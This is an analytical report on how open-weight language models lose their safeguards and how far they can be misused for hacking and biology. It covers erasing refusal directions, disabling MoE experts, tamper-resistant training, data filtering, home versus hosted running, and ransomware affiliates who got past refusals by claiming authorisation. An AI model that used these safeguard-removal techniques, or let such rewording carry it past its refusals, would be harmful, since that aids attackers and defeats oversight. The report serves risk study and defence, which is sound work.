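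SaferAI's and CAISI's findings conflict less than they seem to. SaferAI's "none" matches CAISI's result on the agent tasks. The findings differ on openly malicious questions, which SaferAI's tasks may not have resembled, so SaferAI's result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 has no refusal training.

CAISI's comparison also favours the American models in one respect. It tested them as offered to the public, with any filters their developers had added, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. This fairly reflects what users of each model face, but it can't separate the effect of weak refusal training from that of having no filter. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test a copy with its refusals removed.

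The tests used an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 because that seems to be the version Z.ai runs for its own customers. CAISI checked the copy by reproducing two of Z.ai's scores, in science and mathematics. These scores can miss a change in refusals, so the results may not carry over exactly to the 16-bit release, and are even less likely to carry over to a small home build.

### One person removes the refusals and others download the result

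Removing refusals from a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes rented data-centre machines and some expertise, but using the altered model takes neither. Whoever removes the refusals can publish the altered weights, and someone else can make quantised builds of them. Other users can then download a file and open it in the same program they use for any other model. If 1,000 people download a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the cost is $4.40 per person.

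Versions of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed were online within days of its release, according to Vonk, who adds that the people who publish such versions are accountable to no one.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the largest count of such copies, identified 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with removed or weakened safeguards. A repository is a single download page, and one altered model can have several, for example one for each quantised build, so the number of distinct models is smaller. More than half of the models came in GGUF, the format made for home computers.

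Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions. The altered models complied with 80.0% of these requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Small models lost their refusals as completely as large ones, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

A few people do most of this work. The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads. Those figures are from 2025, and both the number of open-weight models and their abilities have grown since.

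### What the altered copies lose

Removing a model's refusals causes only small measured losses in capability, which makes altered models more of a concern. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 did as well on science questions as the original. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most general tests after removing refusals, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

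These tests consist mostly of short questions. Long agent tasks reveal damage in quantised models that short questions don't, and the same could be true of altered models. A home user may also run a heavily quantised build of an already altered model, and so incur both losses. Quality varies between publishers, and a careless alteration can damage a model more than Anthropic's careful one did.

### Why people want models that don't refuse

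Many people who download these copies have no harmful purpose. Early chat models were known for refusing innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Novelists want models that will write convincing villains. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove refusals its developer had built in, so that it would answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors.

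Security work is the strongest case, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. A hosted model with strict safeguards can obstruct security work, because it can't easily distinguish a defender from an intruder. For example, Claude's refusals stopped SaferAI's tests, although the testers meant no harm.

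People disagree about whether such cases justify releasing the weights. In The Next Web's account, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack.

The Hugging Face case is an argument for giving defenders a model that will help them, which isn't quite the same as giving it to everyone. Anthropic's programme tries to help defenders while limiting access to vetted organisations. But a small company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply, whereas it could use an open-weight model without applying.

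### Are mixture-of-experts models more fragile?

An MoE model may have a weak point that a dense model lacks. If the router sends harmful requests to a few experts that have learned to refuse, disabling or bypassing those experts might remove the refusals without changing the rest of the model.

In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts responsible for refusals in a Qwen3 model with 6,144 experts. Disabling just 12 of them (0.2%) cut the refusal rate by 22%. That is a large effect for so few experts, but most refusals survived, so the model can't have learned to refuse only in those 12.

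Other studies produced bigger effects. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, changed which experts could run in six models. This could raise the models' safety scores by up to 20% or lower them by up to 41%, and combined with existing jailbreaks it removed their safeguards entirely. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) disabled about 3% of the neurons in selected expert layers of eight MoE models, which raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 7.4% to 64.9%.

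Refusals in dense models also depend on a small share of the weights, so these results don't show that refusals are easier to remove from MoE models. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting about 3% of the parameters of dense Llama 2 models destroyed their refusals but left most other abilities intact. That 3% and the 3% in Wu and colleagues' work measure different things.

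The design of an MoE model also limits how far refusal can be confined to a few experts. All the experts in a layer take the same list of numbers as input for a token, and the layer adds their output back to that list. The attention step and any shared experts, which run for every token, use it too. Every later layer can therefore use a refusal direction in the list, whichever experts run. This helps explain why methods developed on dense models can also work on MoE models.

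Refusals probably depend on particular experts more in some models than in others, just as the effect of running fewer experts per token varied between models. Differences in refusal training may explain some of this variation, since developers can train similar architectures in very different ways.

Safety training can itself leave refusals concentrated in parts of the model. *RASA* (2026) found that ordinary safety training of MoE models sometimes reduces harmful answers by changing which experts handle a request. The experts that would have produced those answers remain unchanged, so a change in routing can bring the answers back. *RASA* instead holds the router fixed and retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks rely on, which spreads refusal behaviour to parts of the model that lacked it.

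Another method protects the routing during later training. Jaehan Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) observed in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that training on harmful examples shifts harmful requests away from the experts that used to handle them, and they added a penalty for such shifts. In the small model OLMoE, this cut a harmfulness score after training on harmful examples from 62.0 to 5.0, with less than 1% loss on ordinary tasks.

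The penalty works only if the person doing the training applies it. A company that lets customers retrain a model on its servers can require it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Spreading refusals across more experts changes the released file itself, and would make them harder to remove by disabling a handful of experts. It gives much less protection against someone who retrains the whole model. GLM-5.3, a very large MoE model, lost nearly all its refusals for $4,400.

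## Can safeguards be built to survive changes to the weights?

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, and filters and account bans work only on the developer's servers, so a more durable safeguard for a downloaded model has to be built into the weights. Researchers have tried two main strategies. One is to train the finished model so that later tampering either fails or ruins the model. The other is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model is of little use to an attacker even without its refusals.

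### Training against a simulated attacker

In ordinary safety training, the developer looks for weights that make the model refuse harmful requests. Tamper-resistant training adds the requirement that the model still refuse after someone else has trained it further. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two prominent methods, TAR and SEAM.

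TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, runs a small simulated attack inside every round of training:

1. The program copies the current model and trains the copy on harmful examples for a few steps.
2. It measures how readily the altered copy answers harmful requests.
3. It changes the original's weights so that the same attack would leave a copy more inclined to refuse.
4. It also penalises any change that makes the original worse on harmless text.

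With θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated tampering, the training minimises

average of harm(attack(θ)) + λ × damage to ordinary ability(θ)

The number λ sets how much the developer values ordinary ability over resistance. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 rounds with 4 to 16 simulated steps in each. A real attacker can train for thousands of steps, but simulating that many in every round would take a great deal of computation.

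SEAM tries to make tampering ruin the model. During training, the program repeatedly calculates a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful answers and g_ordinary the gradient for ordinary text. If an attacker takes a step of size η to improve the harmful answers, the error on ordinary text changes by approximately

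−η × (g_harm · g_ordinary)

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the error on ordinary text rises. SEAM trains the model towards weights where this happens, so that anyone training it to give harmful answers also makes it worse at other tasks. But the formula holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the weights change.

### How these defences fare in tests

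In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version whose score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they would have counted badly damaged models as successful attacks. The most harmful-looking copy of Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

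A grader scored the replies from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering or jailbreaks, and most of these did about as badly as the ordinary version. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone tampered with it, compared with 45% for the ordinary model and about 10% for guessing. (Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.)

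Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. In a smaller set of tests without added defences, larger models were no more resistant, and Llama 3 70B reached a score of 0.93.

Some defences help against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful examples, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a user who doesn't notice a few bad examples in a large training dataset, but it does little against someone who picks the data to remove refusals.

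Random damage is also easier to guard against than deliberate tampering. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a short final stage to safety training that tests the model with slightly disturbed weights and favours changes that keep it safe under those conditions. This stage is designed for noise and quantisation, so it may suit people who make small home builds.

### Defences miss the attacks they didn't simulate

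TAR and SEAM were both designed to resist an attacker who trains the model further. Kuo and colleagues tested them against attacks that involve no training, including erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described two years earlier. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is an older and easier knowledge test than MMLU-Pro, and guessing gives a score of 25%.

| Safeguard | Harmful replies, no attack | Harmful replies, refusal direction erased | MMLU score, no attack |
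|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

The third column overstates how often a single altered copy would answer, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 altered versions answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. TAR may give some protection here, but its model has lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The protection also seems to depend heavily on details of the training. In a second experiment with the same base model and the same requests, TAR gave harmful replies 83% of the time after the direction was erased.

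The second experiment also tested attacks that trained the models further. After these attacks, the ordinary model gave harmful replies to 77% of requests, compared with 73% for the model protected with SEAM and 50% for the one protected with TAR. SEAM barely helped, even against the kind of attack it was designed to resist.

Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, which simulates the erasing attack during training. By itself, it cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but had no effect on attacks by further training. Combined with TAR, it left the success rates at 67% for the erasing attack and 43% for further training. A developer could keep adding simulated attacks, but attackers can choose their method after the model is released.

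According to Kuo and colleagues, the deeper problem is that these defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model. They make it harder to reach, but an attacker needs only one route that the training did not cover.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid that difficulty by removing dangerous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

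O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which were really about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they skipped this second check and discarded everything the first stage had caught, about 8% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

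To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless facts that overlap with knowledge useful for biological weapons. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a format in which the model can't compare the options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

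O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not undo the effect of the filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

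The attack still used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The models were also small, had no chat training and were far weaker than current ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that larger models may need much more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something may have to retrain the model from scratch.

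How much text the developer removes seems to matter a lot. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data was not halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. Half the papers on a subject probably still contain most of the important facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject.

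### What the model can read, it can use

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in the models as released, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

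This is a serious limit for home use, because the owner of a local model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, since a person with the search engine could read the same pages without it. But experts find and interpret technical papers much better than novices do, and models that know the subject may have the same advantage over models that don't. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested this in large models.

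### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data seems to prevent a model from learning specific facts, but not from acquiring general tendencies. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, but can learn precise scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them.

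Hacking depends partly on such facts but also on general programming skill. Moonshot AI tried to reduce hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training and measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

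The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the uncut one (19% against 9.5%), which may matter to an attacker who needs several steps in a row to succeed. But it is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, even though Moonshot tried to limit that skill.

This was a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added at the end, across hundreds of kinds of task, so the cuts probably applied only to this later training and left in place whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's account of the reduction unusually frank for a model launch, and few other developers have published a comparison of this kind.

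Most of the remaining skill probably comes from training that makes the model a better programmer. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about it, run experiments and keep going when they fail. Fixing the flaw requires nearly all of the same steps. When Wallace and colleagues tried to turn gpt-oss into a better hacker, they found that it failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising ideas. Better training for ordinary programming would correct those faults and make the model better at hacking, even if the training data included nothing about cyberattacks.

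A developer could remove more, but would soon be removing material that defenders and ordinary programmers need. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can work for abilities so closely tied to useful ones. The overlap is smaller in biology. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses can still help most of its users, though not researchers working on vaccines against those viruses.

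### Testing the worst case before release

Whichever strategy developers use, testing only the version they plan to release can't show what a determined user could turn it into. They can also attack the model themselves before release, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which was released in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

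They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material on the stages of creating a biological threat. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

OpenAI mainly asked whether the altered model would reach the level its safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3 because the company had already judged o3 to be below High.

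| Field | Altered gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Biology, four outside tests by SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | Solved no simulated network attacks without hints |

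Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The hacking training hardly helped, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

A test like this sets only a lower limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The result also dates from 2025, and the weights will still be available to people who have better methods and data.

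OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. This comparison makes release too easy to justify if every developer relies on it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single release appearing responsible.

Few other developers have reported tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. Six reports mentioned some selection of training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only gpt-oss came with tests of tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported.

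Outside testers can do part of the work if they get access early enough. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot launched on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. Those eleven days may be enough to measure the model's existing abilities, but they leave very little time for the further training that a worst-case test requires.

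### What durability costs the attacker

Casper and colleagues point out that anyone can undo any safeguard in the weights with enough further training on enough data. So a developer can only hope to make tampering too expensive for most attackers. Researchers usually report durability in training steps, which can make a defence sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

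*Deep Ignorance* gives enough detail to work out a price. Each attack of about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's GLM-5.3 figures assume, that comes to

17 hours × 2 cards × $2 = $68

Someone who has prepared the software and data for 100 training steps can easily pay for 10,000. Retraining a model the size of GLM-5.3 would cost considerably more, but Anthropic spent $4,400 on removing that model's refusals, which suggests that the cost of computing power alone won't stop a serious attacker.

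Good training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a research collection of 24,453 biology documents that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the material is fairly harmless. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble something similar, and dangerous material would probably be even harder to collect. That would be a much higher barrier than the computing bill, though nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs. The barrier is probably lower for hacking, because competition challenges are public and a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked.

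Many attackers may never have to pay these costs, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered or choose a different model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, while the trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. DeepSeek's model also has open weights and is much cheaper to run, because its main parameters are at most a fifth of the size.

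## Does it matter whether the model runs at home or on a server?

Given the same weights and settings, an open-weight model gives essentially the same answers on a laptop as in a data centre. Location matters because a company that runs the model for other people can monitor what they do with it and stop them. Most protections disappear when the developer releases the weights, whether or not anyone then runs them at home, although people often treat "open" and "local" as the same thing.

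### Five ways to use a model

| Where the model runs | Who can filter and log prompts | Who can cut the user off | Can the developer patch or withdraw it? | Can the user alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's service | The developer | The developer | Yes, for everyone | No |
| Open weights, developer's service | The developer | The developer, but the user can go elsewhere | Only on its own service | Not on the service |
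| Open weights, another host | The host, if it wants to | The host | No, though the host can | Usually not |
| Open weights, rented processors | Normally only the user | The rental company | No | Yes |
| Open weights, home computer | Only the user | Nobody | No | Yes |

Anthropic controls every copy of Claude, so it can fix a fault for all customers at once. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company has also blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development".

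Z.ai can also filter prompts and ban customers on its own service, but a banned customer can take the same model to another host or download it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss of control as permanent. The loss is the largest step in the table, and it happens before anyone runs the model at home.

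Other hosts vary widely. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) describes a service that runs GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on sealed hardware, so that even the company can't read its customers' conversations. The service also accepts Bitcoin, which Lee notes can make a careful customer anonymous. Such a service leaves almost as few records as a home computer.

A person who rents processors can load any copy of a model, including one with its refusals removed. The rental company normally doesn't see the prompts, but it has a payment record and terms of service. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of privately run AI servers, points out that cloud companies can disable a machine or revoke its credentials, while nobody can do either to a computer in a house.

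Running the model at home removes the hosting company, the payment record and the terms of service. A shop may know who bought a high-memory Mac, but most people who buy one want it for ordinary work. Some misuse can still leave evidence outside the home. Wherever the model runs, an AI agent that breaks into a company has to connect to the company's network, where the company's defences can detect it. Someone who asks a local model about dangerous biology leaves no such trace, at least until they try to buy materials.

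### What does home running add to the risk?

The marginal risk of a technology is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do without it, so it depends on the alternative. Releasing a dangerous model's weights can add a lot of risk compared with keeping the model closed. Once the weights are out, running the model at home adds only the misuse that a host or rental company would have prevented or discouraged.

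Running a model locally could still allow a lot of misuse. It needs no account, so it is open to people whom a host has banned and to people who would hesitate to leave a record. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, adds that criminals who now buy stolen access keys or specially made malicious chatbots could use a downloaded model to write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

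Small models can write such texts, and a home computer can run them fast enough. At 39 tokens per second, the speed of the laptop that ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a computer produces about 3.4 million tokens a day, enough for 11,000 emails of 300 tokens. A host would charge about a dollar for that much text from a small model, so the criminal saves almost no money by working at home. The advantage of working at home is that no host can notice the same message going out thousands of times.

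Being able to run a model at home matters less for determined, well-organised groups, because they can rent machines. A server with eight data-centre graphics cards costs $16 an hour at the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic assumed for its work on GLM-5.3. The price of a 512 GB Mac would pay for almost 1,400 hours on that server, which would also be much faster. Running at home matters more for a bored teenager or an angry ex-employee, who might use a model already on their laptop but wouldn't set up a rented server.

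How much those people matter depends on how far a model can make up for lack of skill. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026), of Cisco's Talos security group, analysed logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools. Biasini found that novices could make working malicious programs, but the programs had limited functions and the novices had little ability to improve them. Skilled attackers got far more out of the same tools. RAND, a research organisation, is more worried about novices, as the title of its *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* indicates. If RAND is right, each new generation of models makes casual users more dangerous, and deterring them with an account and a payment record becomes more valuable.

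GLM-5.3 Flash, which built a working Chrome attack in Anthropic's tests, fits on a 256 GB Mac. The objection that the most dangerous open models are too big for home hardware holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which almost no private buyers can run at home.

### A simulated break-in at home speed

The third reply is that home computers are too slow for long autonomous attacks. AISI's tests let us check this. Its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, and it allows an AI agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

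Large models run at about 20 tokens per second on the better home machines. If the model had to generate the entire allowance, one attempt would take almost two months:

100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000,000 seconds, or 58 days

But the model generates only a small part of the tokens that count towards the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the limit covers everything the model reads as well as its reasoning and replies. An agent rereads the conversation at every step, so the same text counts each time. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the agent writes 1,000 more, that step uses 101,000 tokens, about 1% of which the model wrote.

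The price of a run gives a rough idea of the real share. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, or $0.46 per million on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3, a model of the same size, at $0.26 per million tokens for stored input, $1.40 for new input and $4.40 for output. Suppose that GLM-5.2 costs the same and that all its input was stored. With f for the share of tokens that the model generated:

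0.26 × (1 − f) + 4.40 × f = 0.46, so f ≈ 4.8%

Any new input would make the generated share smaller, so 4.8% is an upper limit at these prices. The model would therefore generate at most 4.8 million tokens, which would take 2.8 days at 20 tokens per second. Processing the input adds little time if the computer keeps its KV cache. Processing all the input from scratch at 1,000 tokens per second, an optimistic speed for a model this large, would add about 26 hours.

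A home attempt therefore takes three or four days instead of 58. On Z.ai's service, where GLM-5.3 writes about 90 tokens per second, the writing would take about 15 hours. A patient attacker could accept that difference for a single attempt. The home computer is at a greater disadvantage when most attempts fail, because ten attempts in a row would take a month or more, whereas a customer of a hosted service can run all ten at once. The estimate of three or four days is also probably too favourable to the home computer, because long contexts slow generation and heavy quantisation does the most harm on long tasks like this one.

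Stopping early lowers an attacker's success rate less than one might expect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token allowance raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so halving it would lower the rate by about that amount. Some hard tasks need long runs, though. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks became solvable only when it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens.

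Slow generation makes home attacks less convenient but doesn't rule them out. The low price of hosted runs is a better reason to doubt that attackers will work at home. AISI estimates that a full hosted run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $1.19, so an attacker who can get away with using a host has little reason to spend $22,299 on a Mac.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

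The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few networks. A model can also stall in these tests either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, which AISI gives as another reason for caution.

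Refusals barely affected the July results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

Kimi K3 came out the same month. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it jointly on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. The table shows their published results, with a dash where they gave no figure. The American models had their system-level safeguards switched off.

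| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models, but it completed a whole attack once, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model and reached a similar conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one. The hardest of Irregular's three kinds of test was finding new flaws in real software,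 and K3 found none that were verified.

People drew opposite conclusions from these results. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in that view. The DeepLearning.AI article replied that the alarm might be greater than the threat, since Kimi K3 hadn't gained full control through any of the 41 flaws. In September, Anthropic undercut that reassurance by reporting that GLM-5.3 could produce complete Chrome attacks.

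In December AISI tested K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the model's weights in early November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has stayed broadly the same, while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen.

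*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Neither completed AISI's hardest network, which two OpenAI models had completed the week before.

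K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to alter it or use a jailbreak. An attacker gains very little by removing refusals from the weights of a model like this, and the only remaining obstacle is a host that filters prompts or bans accounts. Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would still pay only about $140 per success.

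No one defends any of AISI's simulated networks, so AISI warns that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended company. RAND wants future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, though it notes that such tests are much more complex and expensive.

All of these results come from models too large for ordinary home computers. Martin reports a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027. Models small enough for a home machine should reach it later. In general ability, models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a home model could match the Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 by about spring 2027. It may well take longer, because open models lag further behind in hacking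 than in general ability, and a home copy loses some quality to quantisation.

### Is there evidence of misuse at home?

Criminals use AI in real attacks, but the best-documented cases involve hosted models. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes files that affiliates of two ransomware groups left exposed on a server, including 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. The affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the break-ins while a person reviewed each step.

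The agents ran on commercial models that the attackers reached through OpenRouter. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as authorised security work. The attackers used hosted models even though they had good reason to avoid leaving records with a company. Evidently the hosted models were good enough, and their safeguards weak enough, that the attackers didn't need to run their own.

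Biasini's logs support the same conclusion. Most of the attackers got what they wanted just by telling the model that they had permission. One switched from a model that refused to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the feared pattern, though an uncensored model can run on a hosted server as well as at home.

The logs came from programs for using cloud models, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so attackers who used only local models would hardly appear in them. The same bias affects other evidence. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, based on security analyses by AI companies. These companies can see what their own customers do, but not what people do with downloaded models.

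To study privately run models, SentinelLABS and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running Ollama that strangers could reach. They found about 175,000 in 130 countries. More than half were on the networks of telephone and broadband companies, which include home connections. Most of the models were small and four-bit formats dominated, so they differed greatly from the models in AISI's tests.

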